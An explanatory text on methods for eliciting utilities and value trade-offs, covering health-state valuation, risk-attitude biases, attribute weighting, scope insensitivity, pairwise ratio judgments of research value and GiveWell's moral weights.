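Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to make the weights cancel. They asked people to imagine having one of two diseases and having to choose an operation before anyone could tell which disease it was. The usual operation would give them 5 years to live with disease 1 and 6 years with disease 2. A new operation would give them 2 years with disease 1 and Y years with disease 2. Participants named the Y that made the operations equally good, and their average answer was 11.3. The researchers then replaced the 6 years with each person's own answer and asked again, and the new average was 17.0.

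Suppose one evaluator gave exactly these answers. If s is the weight she puts on having disease 2 and t the weight she puts on having disease 1, then

s·u(11.3) + t·u(2) = s·u(6) + t·u(5)

s·u(17.0) + t·u(2) = s·u(11.3) + t·u(5)

Moving the terms with t to one side gives

s[u(11.3) − u(6)] = t[u(5) − u(2)] = s[u(17.0) − u(11.3)]

Dividing by s leaves u(11.3) − u(6) = u(17.0) − u(11.3). The step from 6 to 11.3 years is worth as much as the step from 11.3 to 17.0, whatever s and t are, so the researcher doesn't need to know how likely she thinks each disease is. Two more questions gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years a utility of 1, the three values between them have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

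The researchers then asked what chance of the longest survival (otherwise 6 years) would be as good as each intermediate number of years. They ran a similar experiment with investments whose returns depended on an election. If people maximised expected utility, the averages would match the first column.

| Utility from the trade-off method | Probability named, years of life | Probability named, money |
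|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

People seemed much more averse to risk with years of life than with money. The trade-off method gave similar utility curves for both, so Wakker and Deneffe attribute the difference to a stronger certainty effect for years of life, rather than to the usual interpretation that extra years lose their value faster than extra money. The evidence for this is limited. Only 20 people answered the probability questions about years of life. They always answered them last, because the questions used their earlier answers, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

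The trade-off method has several costs:

- Every question involves two gambles, and the method needs one more question than the others to find the same number of utilities.
- Each answer feeds into the next question, so errors accumulate. If they are independent and equally large, the ninth value will be about three times as uncertain as the first.
- The researcher cannot choose the longest survival in advance. Four people had to drop out of the analysis because no number of years was high enough to answer the last question.
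- People can take a shortcut by adding the same amount each time, as 16 of the 81 who answered did. Their utilities then look perfectly proportional to years or money.

For the weights to cancel, the evaluator must also use the same ones in each question. In later versions of prospect theory, the weights stay the same only if the same disease has the worse outcome in every question. The method works better for years and sums of money, which the researcher can adjust finely, than for a short list of illnesses.

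### Correcting the answers

A researcher can instead keep the simpler questions and correct the answers afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, recommend this when there is no time to discuss inconsistencies with each person. For a standard gamble in which the sure outcome is the reference point, the corrected utility is

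u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p))

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. Without probability weighting, this turns the answer of 0.69 back into 0.5. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, it turns an answer of 0.90 into 0.65, and 0.70 into 0.42.

In their experiment, the corrections removed the gap between probability and certainty equivalents. The later test in Murcia was less successful. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods, or ten pairs. For each state and duration, six to nine pairs differed significantly without the correction, and four to seven still did with it. Choosing the parameters to fit the students' own answers reduced the number to between one and four, but a researcher would need answers from several methods to do that.

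The correction requires an assumption about each person's reference point, and it treats everyone as equally averse to losses. In Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's published data for 48 people, answers to the first probability question ranged from 10% to 90%. Some of that range must reflect real differences in values, but a correction based on average behaviour cannot show how much.

### Time trade-offs

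Health economists can avoid gambles by asking people how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the example of choosing between ten years with cancer and a shorter period in perfect health. If someone finds five healthy years equally good, the utility of living with cancer is 5/10 = 0.5. In general, if t years in a health state are as good as x years in perfect health, then t × u = x × 1, so the state's utility u is x/t.

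The formula is correct only if the evaluator values every year equally. She gives up the last years of her life, so if she cares less about the distant future, she will give up more of them and the formula will understate the utility of her illness. Suppose she discounts each year by 5% relative to the one before. Five healthy years are then worth about 4.33 healthy years now, and ten are worth 7.72. Her answer of five years implies a utility of 4.33/7.72 = 0.56, while the usual formula gives 0.5. If she is instead determined to see her grandchildren grow up, she may refuse to give up those years, and the formula would overstate the utility.

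Wakker and Deneffe's participants seemed to value later years less, since they wanted longer and longer extensions for the same gain in utility (5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years). A researcher can adjust for this by measuring how the value of life grows with its length. If value grows in proportion to years^β, and someone considers x years in full health as good as t years in a health state, the utility of that state is (x/t)^β. Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted prospect theory to their gamble data and found β values from 0.65 to 0.86. With those values, an answer of five years out of ten would mean a utility between 0.55 and 0.64.

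### States worse than death

Neither method works in its usual form if the evaluator thinks a state is worse than death. In a time trade-off, she would choose immediate death over ten years in that state, so no positive number of healthy years makes the options equal. In a standard gamble, she would take the operation even if it were certain to kill her.

The interviewer therefore has to ask a different question, such as whether immediate death is better or worse than 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. When the two are equally good, (10 − x)u + x = 0, so u = −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives the state a utility of −1, and someone who needs nine to make up for one gives it −9. The equivalent gamble offers a probability p of full health and 1 − p of the bad state. If the gamble is as good as certain death, u = −p/(1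 − p).

Utilities cannot exceed 1, but those for states worse than death have no lower limit, so one person can dominate an average. If nine people give a state 0.9 and a tenth gives it −9, the average is −0.09. If the researcher replaces every value below −1 with −1, the average is 0.71. Researchers can instead ask how many healthy years would be as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. An answer of x implies a utility of (x − 10)/10, which cannot fall below −1. Here the question itself sets the limit, so a respondent who thinks the state is far worse than that cannot express that view.

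Leaving such people out biases the results too. Bleichrodt and colleagues excluded two of the 65 students from the analysis of state A, but 19 from that of state B, because their choices implied that they did not always want more years. The excluded students gave the lowest utilities, so the remaining students' average would be too high as an estimate of the whole group's utility for state B, although the exclusions did not undermine the comparison of methods.

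### Search procedures and question order

An interviewer usually finds the point of equality by offering a series of choices, and the order of those choices can change the answer. Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs. One used titration, which changes the number in small steps, and the other used a "ping-pong" procedure, which alternates between high and low numbers and gradually closes in on the point of equality. The programs were otherwise identical and covered severe anaemia and chronic bone pain caused by Gaucher's disease, an inherited illness.

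Titration gave utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than the other search procedure, in both standard gambles and time trade-offs. Together, the choice of search procedure and the choice between gambles and trade-offs could shift the average utility of the same health state by as much as 0.28, or 2.8 quality-adjusted life years over a decade. The effect of the search procedure persisted when the volunteers repeated the test in the second and third weeks, and their answers showed no sign of converging. A hospital that compares two treatments should therefore use the same program to measure utilities for both.

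Question order also affects the utilities people report. Healthcare Economist describes a 2019 study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues in which nearly 1,500 people answered time trade-off questions about several health states. Respondents gave the best state a higher utility when the states were presented from worst to best than when the order was mixed, and they gave the worst state a lower utility when the order was best to worst. They gave a middle state a lower utility after the best state, and a higher one after the worst, than when it came first.

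Part of the reason may be that people are surer of their ranking than of the numbers. Suppose someone puts the utility of paralysis between 0.35 and 0.45 and that of cancer between 0.40 and 0.50, and is certain that cancer is better. If she first gives paralysis 0.35, she can then give cancer any value in its range, but if she first gives paralysis 0.45, she can only use the part of cancer's range above 0.45. Healthcare Economist recommends asking the questions in random order. This stops one order from favouring a particular state, but each person's answers still depend on the order she gets.

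### Attitudes to risk, or difficulty and error?

The remedies for gambles treat probability weighting and loss aversion as features of how people respond to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that they are largely mistakes people make because gambles are difficult to value. In the main version of the experiment, 184 people put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. When the set was a lottery, the participant would get the money in one random box. When it was a "mirror", the participant would get the average amount across all the boxes. That amount was certain to be $22.50 for this set, so any other valuation was a mistake.

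People made the same kinds of error in lotteries and mirrors. They overvalued sets in which few boxes contained money and undervalued sets in which most did, and they did the reverse for losses. This pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one task also tended to deviate more in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of people showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

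In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and concluded that the instructions had confused participants. Three quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Confusion can make people appear to overweight small chances and underweight large ones when they do neither, because there is more room for error on one side of the correct value than on the other. Suppose a third of people name a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50, and everyone else answers correctly. A set of 100 boxes with $25 in ten of them, worth $2.50, would get an average value of $5.83, and a set with $25 in 90 of them, worth $22.50, would get $19.17.

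Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) points out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors became rarer as people were corrected. Among those who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, whereas the critics had reported the median. Both results can be true if most careful participants valued mirrors correctly and a minority made large mistakes. But some of that minority may have answered at random, which would shift the average in the same direction.

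*Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms* supports the critics. It applied a simple test to the mirror experiment, and 55% of people failed by valuing 90 boxes of $25 less than ten such boxes. Those who passed valued mirrors much closer to their true worth. The mirror experiment is therefore weak evidence that difficulty explains most of what people do with gambles, although it shows that confused answers can look like attitudes to risk.

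A related dispute concerns the common ratio effect. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four gives her a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility theory, she must still prefer the $3,000 option, but many people switch, and researchers have long cited this as evidence of the certainty effect.

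Random error could cause some of the switching. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors of the same size reverse more choices. If 80% of choices favour the $3,000 in the first pair, the formula for the usual reward model in RLHF predicts that only 59% will in the second, even if nobody's preferences change. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) therefore had 900 people state values in linked pairs of questions instead of choosing, and found no systematic preference of this kind.

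Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) disagree. They developed a stricter test based on pairs of choices and proved that it remains unbiased under the standard models of random choice. When they applied it to existing data, the common ratio effect was still highly prevalent. Some of the disagreement may come from the response mode, since one team studied stated values and the other studied choices. The size of the chances and prizes also matters. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan and colleagues (2026) found patterns across combinations of the two that no leading theory explains.

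Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that probability weighting can reflect both attitudes and errors. Kahneman and Tversky derived prospect theory from general principles of perception and never claimed that the behaviour it describes was rational, so difficulty may contribute to probability weighting. On this view, researchers should remove the distortion from health utilities whether it comes from risk or from difficulty, as the 2001 corrections were meant to do.

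Deciding how much of the distortion to remove is harder. When Oprea had people state a value directly instead of using price lists, valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. If the distortion depends that much on the format, weights estimated from one kind of question may not correct the answers to another.

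## Importance weights, ratios and quantities

The question "Which matters more, health or income?" has no answer until someone states the amounts. Most people would pay a dollar to avoid a week of flu, but most would also accept a week of flu for a year's salary. Baron (2000) observes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that people will nonetheless call health more important while paying little attention to how much of each is at stake. Analysts often ask for such judgments and put the answers into a formula that ranks hospitals, road schemes or jobs.

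### What a weight measures

The usual formula adds up an option's scores on its separate attributes:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 100 for the best. Each w is an attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If an option moves from worst to best on the first attribute and nothing else changes, V rises by 100 × w₁. A weight is therefore the value of moving from worst to best on that attribute, relative to doing so on the others, rather than the attribute's importance in general.

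The formula works only if the trade-off between any two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third. This condition fails for an applicant who values vacation more when a job has long hours. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which advises British officials, treats the answer "it depends" as a warning sign when people compare two attributes.

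Suppose an applicant is considering jobs that pay between $25,000 and $35,000 and offer between 5 and 25 days of vacation. She would give up at most $5,000 of salary to go from 5 days to 25, and she values every dollar equally and every day equally. The full range of vacation is then worth half the full range of salary, so vacation has a weight of 1/3 and salary 2/3, and each day is worth $250.

Now suppose the jobs with the most and the least vacation drop out, which leaves a range of 10 to 20 days. Ten days are worth $2,500, a quarter of the salary range. The weight of vacation relative to salary should therefore halve, from 1/2 to 1/4, which makes the weights 0.2 and 0.8. Her values have not changed. If she keeps the old weights because vacation matters to her as much as ever, the formula treats a day as worth $500, and it can pick the wrong job:

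| | Salary | Vacation | Score with new weights | Score with old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job P | $30,000 | 20 days | 60 | 67 |
| Job Q | $33,000 | 12 days | 68 | 60 |

Job Q pays $3,000 more and offers eight fewer days, which she values at $2,000, so she should prefer Q.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting makes the evaluator compare the moves themselves. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes down the worst and best level of every attribute.
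2. The evaluator imagines an option that is at its worst on everything, and says which single attribute she would move to its best level first. That move, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. She says which attribute she would move next, and rates that swing as a percentage of the first one.
4. She does the same for the remaining attributes.
5. The analyst divides each rating by the total.

If the applicant gives 100 points to the $10,000 of salary, 50 to the 20 days of vacation and 25 to a commute of half an hour instead of an hour, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

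The Government Analysis Function says that weights based only on attribute names are not valid. For instance, safety may get a very high weight even though the options hardly differ in safety. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British government's rules for appraising public spending, calls swing weighting the critical element of the method.

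### Weights that ignore the range

When attribute ranges change, people do not adjust their weights enough, even when they can see the ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared people's new weights with the ones the theory requires. People either stated ratios of importance directly or judged options, and the researchers used regression to estimate weights from those judgments. The adjustment was too small with both methods, but less so with regression.

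They measured this adjustment with a range sensitivity index, which divides the change people made in w/(1 − w), where w is a weight, by the change they should have made. An index of 0 means no adjustment, and 1 means the right adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. For the job applicant, w/(1 − w) for vacation should fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With an index of 0.34, it falls only to about 0.42, and the formula values a day of vacation at $415 instead of $250.

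The form of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995) tested three ways of obtaining weights, partly with the salary and vacation ranges above, and Monat gives these index values:

| Method | What the respondent does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | Rates how important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | Compares the full move on one attribute with the full move on another | 0.62 |
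| Trade-off | Shrinks the larger move until the two are equally good | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Baron reports that he and Joshua Greene reduced the problem further by not stating a range for either attribute. They asked people to name a tax rise and a percentage cut in land purchases for national parks that would be equally bad, instead of asking what tax rise they would accept to prevent a 10% cut. People can hardly overlook either amount when they have to name both.

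Some of the evidence for range neglect is weaker than it looks. Monat lists six experiments by Jane Beattie and Baron among the failures. Weights did not respond to the range in five of them, but Baron describes the work as encouraging. The participants rated whole options, such as a purchase at a certain price and distance, and the researchers worked out how many dollars made up for an extra minute of travel. That exchange rate should stay the same when the range changes, unlike a weight attached to a whole range.

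Monat's own remedy is to let people keep their general importance weights and change the scales instead. Suppose a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100 and is the best of three cars on everything except price. The Saturn costs $16,000, and the Cavalier costs $15,900 and has the worst fuel economy and style. If the analyst spreads the $200 difference over the full scale from 0 to 10, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the Accord 3.0. Properly adjusted weights would cut price's weight to about 0.18 and put the Accord far ahead. But weights with a range sensitivity index of 0.62, the value Fischer found for swing weighting, would still leave the Cavalier ahead by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat therefore asks the buyer which prices would be excellent and terrible, say $12,000 and $20,000, and scores the cars on that scale. All three then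 score about 5 for price, so the Accord wins because it is better on the other attributes.

In an experiment with 42 people and similar cars, Monat's method ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier for everyone, while swing weights reversed the order for six people. Monat counts those six reversals as errors because the Saturn was slightly better on fuel economy and style and cost only $100 more, but it is not an error to prefer keeping the $100. The method also assumes that people have the same excellent and terrible levels in mind when they state their weights, which Monat presents as a hypothesis for future work. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results give some reason to doubt this assumption, since weights based on a range that people supplied intuitively were no better than the others.

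### Splitting an attribute

People can also give an attribute more weight because the analyst has described it in more detail. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight objectives presented either whole or broken down into parts, and people gave more weight to the objectives that were broken down.

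Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this by proposing that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose a job applicant's true weights are 60% for salary and 40% for working conditions, and she moves only halfway from equal weights to her true ones. With two attributes, she starts at 50% each and ends at 55% for salary and 45% for working conditions. If the questionnaire replaces working conditions with commute, colleagues and office, she starts at 25% for each of the four attributes. The total for the three parts of working conditions then moves from 75% to 57.5%. Salary ends at 42.5% instead of 55%, although the jobs are the same.

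An analyst who knows how far people adjust can use the same model to work back from their stated weights to their true ones. This is harder for one person than for a group. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over many people do not describe individuals and tend towards equal weights, so a shift in the average does not show that each person was biased. The analyst can check directly by having the same evaluator weight the whole attribute and, separately, its parts. If working conditions get 45% as a whole and the parts add up to 57.5%, the analyst can show the evaluator both figures and ask which she means.

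### Anchors

Starting points affect other judgments too. In anchoring, people start from a number they happen to have seen and adjust too little, so their answers stay too close to it. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes an experiment by McElroy and Dowd (2007) in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi River, which is about 2,300 miles. People who first saw "more than 200 miles" gave an average estimate of about 699 miles, while those who first saw "less than 20,000 miles" gave an average of about 10,021 miles. The second average was about 14 times the first, although both hints were true and should have told people little.

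A question about values has no correct answer to check responses against, so researchers look for inconsistency. Sun and colleagues studied the trade-off method, in which people improve one attribute from its worst level until they judge the improvement to be as good as moving another attribute from its worst level to its best. Sun and colleagues expected the starting level to act as an anchor, so that people would stop improving the attribute too soon.

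Suppose the true weights for a flat's rent, size and distance from work are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the evaluator adjusts the improvement in rent to match the full improvement in size, she should stop at 60% of the full improvement in rent, but she stops at 50%. If she instead adjusts the improvement in size to match the full improvement in distance, she should stop at two thirds of the full improvement in size, but she stops at 55%. In both cases, she correctly says that 40% of the full improvement in rent is as good as the full improvement in distance.

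| | Rent | Size | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Weights if she adjusts the rent to match the size | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| Weights if she adjusts the size to match the distance | 47% | 34% | 19% |

The same tendency to stop too soon makes size look less important in one version and more important in the other. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people several versions of a question about choosing an apartment, and found that anchoring significantly affected the weights. Using both the most and the least important attributes as points of comparison reduced the bias, probably because the two errors partly cancel. They will cancel well only if they are about equally large.

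Swing weighting also creates an anchor, the 100 points given to the largest swing. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezaei in which people gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. Swing weighting corrects much of the neglect of attribute ranges, but its weights are still likely to be too close together.

### Scope insensitivity

People also neglect quantities when they state what something is worth, so the value they give barely changes when the quantity changes greatly. This is called scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay for a plan to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Separate groups who read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds gave average answers of $80, $78 and $88.

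An elasticity shows how strongly the answers respond to the quantity. If people would pay P₁ for a quantity Q₁ and P₂ for Q₂, it is

E = ln(P₂/P₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the quantity doubles the value, and an elasticity of 0 means that the quantity has no effect. Between the smallest and largest numbers of birds, the elasticity is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02, so saving ten times as many birds raises the value by about 5%.

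Baron describes a similar result for safety devices in cars, from a 1995 study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips. People would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. The elasticity is ln(1.2)/ln(3), or about 0.17. Surveys in Kenya and Ghana also found weak responses to the number of lives.

Researchers often test only whether the answers for different quantities differ by a statistically significant amount. This test is easy to pass, because with enough respondents even the difference between $80 and $88 would be significant. The elasticity shows whether the answers change enough with quantity to be usable.

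When people's answers respond only weakly to quantity, it is almost impossible to state a value per unit. Suppose, as Baron does, that people would pay $100 for the smaller reduction in risk and $120 for the larger one. Dividing by the risk reduction gives $2.5 million per injury prevented for the smaller reduction and $1 million for the larger. If the amount people would pay keeps falling by a sixth each time the risk reduction is divided by three, they would pay about $69 for a reduction of 0.44 in 100,000, or $15.6 million per injury. The value per injury rises without limit as the reduction shrinks, so a government deciding how much to spend on preventing an injury could get almost any answer by changing the quantity in the question.

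### Reasonable causes of a weak response

A low elasticity can be reasonable, since extra units of many things are worth less than the first ones. A family may value a second local park far less than the first. But diminishing value would have to be extreme to explain the answers about birds. The first 2,000 birds would be worth 4 cents each, and the next 198,000 would be worth 0.004 cents each. It is hard to see why someone would care a thousand times less about each of the other birds. Limited income does not explain the answers either, because $80 would not use up most people's budgets.

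Respondents may instead have valued something other than the number of birds. The survey also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cares whether the species survive could reasonably conclude that all three plans make little difference to their survival. Others may have doubted that the plan would work, or treated the question as a request to give something to wildlife. In these cases, the answers may be sensible, but they do not measure the value of saving a given number of birds.

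Researchers can ask respondents afterwards how many birds they had in mind and whether they believed the plan would work. The economist Peter Diamond and others proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test, which allows for diminishing value. One group says what it would pay to protect 100,000 birds. A second group learns that those birds are already safe and says what it would pay to protect another 100,000. A third group values all 200,000 together. The first two amounts should add up to the third, apart from a small adjustment because paying for the first plan leaves people with less money. Answers of $80, $80 and $88 would fail the test, and no rate of diminishing value could explain them. Answers could also fail because respondents disbelieve one version of the plan more than another.

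Baron suggests that people often confuse an amount with a proportion. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but far fewer would do so for $5 off a $125 jacket. Baron also found that people would pay less for medical insurance when more patients could not be cured, even if the number of cures stayed the same. A proportion is informative when a number means little on its own, as with an unfamiliar test score, but the driver saves $5 in either case.

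Baron measured this confusion in an online experiment with 53 people. Participants said what they would pay to buy from a shop half an hour away instead of one an hour and a half away. On average, they valued the saved hour at $15.68 when buying a $90 CD player and at $29.44 when buying a $270 television, so tripling the price nearly doubled the value of an hour. This is also a problem for surveys that infer trade-offs from ratings of whole options, because the resulting exchange rate may hold only for the prices used.

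### Asking how many times better

Some researchers avoid attributes and units by asking how many times better one thing is than another. The answers should multiply. If blindness in one eye is a fifth as bad as total blindness, and total blindness is half as bad as death, then blindness in one eye is a tenth as bad as death. Baron reports that people do not adjust enough when the standard of comparison changes, so they may say that blindness in one eye is also a fifth as bad as death.

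In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) used ratio questions to value research, which is much harder to value than an illness. He asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to judge 15 documents. These ranged from an internet forum comment to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. Sempere hoped to combine the answers into a common unit of research value that could later help funders judge new projects. He estimated that the six researchers would influence several million dollars of grants.

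The researchers each spent one or two hours using a web application that Sempere describes in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*. It showed two documents at a time and asked, "How much more valuable is the first option compared to the second one?" A user could answer, for example, that Shannon's work was worth 50 times as much as a popular book on psychology. The application sorted the documents as the user answered, so it needed only some of the 105 possible pairs and prevented users from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Sempere varied the pairs because comparing every document with the same one would hide any inconsistency.

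The six researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but agreed much less about the ratios between their values. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one document was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, and mostly was, yet two of his documents differed in value by a factor of 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his comparisons were used.

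The values the researchers gave the documents also covered very different ranges. Fin Moorhouse valued the best document about 126,000 times as highly as the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Sempere is cautious about these results. The participants had little time, and he thinks they would have been more consistent if they had had more. Some did not know what "value" referred to, which could have been a document's total contribution or its counterfactual contribution, for example. He writes that he would specify this in any repeat of the study. He had expected the average to be a good estimate of the truth, but came to doubt this because the average of poor judgments may also be poor. He suspects that funders disagree just as widely, but he did not test this.

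Comments from two participants help to explain the disagreement. Linch Zhang said he had little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made unless he had thought hard about it, because a few specific consequences account for most of the impact. Leech defended a range of 11 orders of magnitude. He estimated that a short wiki entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Together these give a factor of 100 billion. The calculation is useful because others can dispute each number, but it assumes that value grows in proportion to all three. If value grew with the square root of each, the factor would be about 316,000. Much of the gap between Leech and Moorhouse could come from an assumption of this kind that neither had stated.

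### Reconciling inconsistent ratios

Ratios need a geometric mean rather than the ordinary average used for ratings. Suppose one person says that A is worth ten times as much as B, and another says that B is worth ten times as much as A. The ordinary average of 10 and 0.1 makes A worth 5.05 times as much as B, but averaging the reversed ratios makes B worth 5.05 times as much as A. The geometric mean, √(10 × 0.1) = 1, makes A and B equal in both cases.

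In an example from Sempere's description of the application, one person says that A is worth 2 times as much as B, B 10 times as much as C, and A 100 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 20 times as much as C, not 100. To reconcile such answers, Sempere's method takes the geometric mean of the ratios from the different routes between two items, which here is √(20 × 100), or about 45.

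Another method finds the values that fit all the answers as closely as possible. If bᵢ is the logarithm of item i's value, the analyst chooses the b's that minimise the sum of

(log of the stated ratio of i to j − (bᵢ − bⱼ))²

This method is least squares on logarithms. Here the direct answer is five times the implied one, and the method spreads that factor equally over the three answers. It multiplies the first two by the cube root of 5, about 1.71, and divides the third by the same number.

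| Comparison | Stated ratio | Reconciled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 3.4 |
| B to C | 10 | 17 |
| A to C | 100 | 58 |

The reconciled ratios multiply correctly, apart from rounding. The result of 58 is closer to the direct answer than Sempere's 45, because least squares gives more weight to a single answer than to the product of two, each of which may contain an error. For Yagudin's 400 and 33, the geometric mean is about 115, while least squares on just the four answers behind those figures gives about 62.

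Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, applied least squares to all of Sempere's data. For five of the six researchers, the typical error in an answer was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech it was about 9, although Sempere had called him generally consistent. Without four unusual answers, Leech was about as consistent as the others. Moss's estimates also put Leech's range at about nine orders of magnitude instead of 12.6, so part of the larger range came from how Sempere combined the answers.

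Moss was impressed by the researchers' agreement, which scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The score compares the logarithms of their values, and the list included both a forum comment and the founding work of a scientific field, so some agreement was easy to achieve. The estimates were still very uncertain. The 95% interval for the combined value of Shannon's work ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference document, a paper on how measures fail when people optimise for them.

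Moss advises evaluators not to try to be consistent as they answer. If someone calculates her third answer from her first two, it contains no new information, and the errors in the first two carry over. Baron and his colleagues, by contrast, showed people where their judgments of health were inconsistent and asked them to resolve the conflicts. Nobody objected seriously, and different methods of measurement agreed better afterwards. A researcher can combine the two approaches by having evaluators answer each question separately before showing them where their answers conflict. The researcher should keep the original answers, because the size of the conflicts shows how much to trust the final values.

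Calculation can't repair an error that runs through all the answers. Suppose the first item is worth 9 times as much as the second, and the second 9 times as much as the third, so the first is worth 81 times as much as the third. An evaluator who shrinks every ratio to its square root will answer 3, 3 and 9. These answers are consistent with each other, so least squares would leave them alone. Averaging also can't settle what "value" meant when some people judged total contributions and others counterfactual ones. Logarithms don't work for zero or negative values, such as the value of harmful research, a problem Sempere ran into in later work.

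The geometric mean can mislead a funder even when every answer is positive. If a project is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 10,000, its expected value is about 5,000 units, but the geometric mean is 100. The geometric mean is suitable for removing errors in people's answers, but not for averaging over real uncertainty about what a project will achieve.

Sempere later changed the application so that people could enter a range, such as "1 to 10", and he used ranges in a second study, on AI risk. Moss doubts that ranges are worth the extra effort, since the conflicts between simple answers already show how unsure someone is. Ranges for ratios do have one clear advantage over ranges in a common unit. An evaluator may have no idea whether curing 100 people of blindness is worth $100,000 or $100 million, and her range for curing 500 people would be just as wide. The two ranges would overlap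 almost entirely, which would wrongly suggest that she could not tell which was better, even though she could say with confidence that curing 500 people is about five times as valuable.

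## Questions about lives and money: hypothetical answers and refusals to trade

A funder choosing between malaria prevention and cash for poor families has to decide how many times better it is to prevent a child's death than to raise someone's income. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, states such judgments openly as moral weights. GiveWell (2025) uses the term for the number of units of value it assigns to a good outcome, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

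Suppose a malaria programme would prevent the deaths of ten young children, and a cash programme of the same cost would double consumption for 2,000 people for a year. If doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as one unit, the cash programme is worth 2,000 units. The malaria programme is worth less (1,430 units) if preventing a child's death has a weight of 143, but more (3,180 units) if the weight is 318. Both weights come from a single survey, in which the same people answered two kinds of question.

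### From staff opinions to a survey

Until 2019, GiveWell used the median of the weights its staff submitted. Early that year, the medians were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for an adult's. The staff knew little about the lives of the people affected, and the weights could shift when staff members joined or left. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to question people living in extreme poverty.

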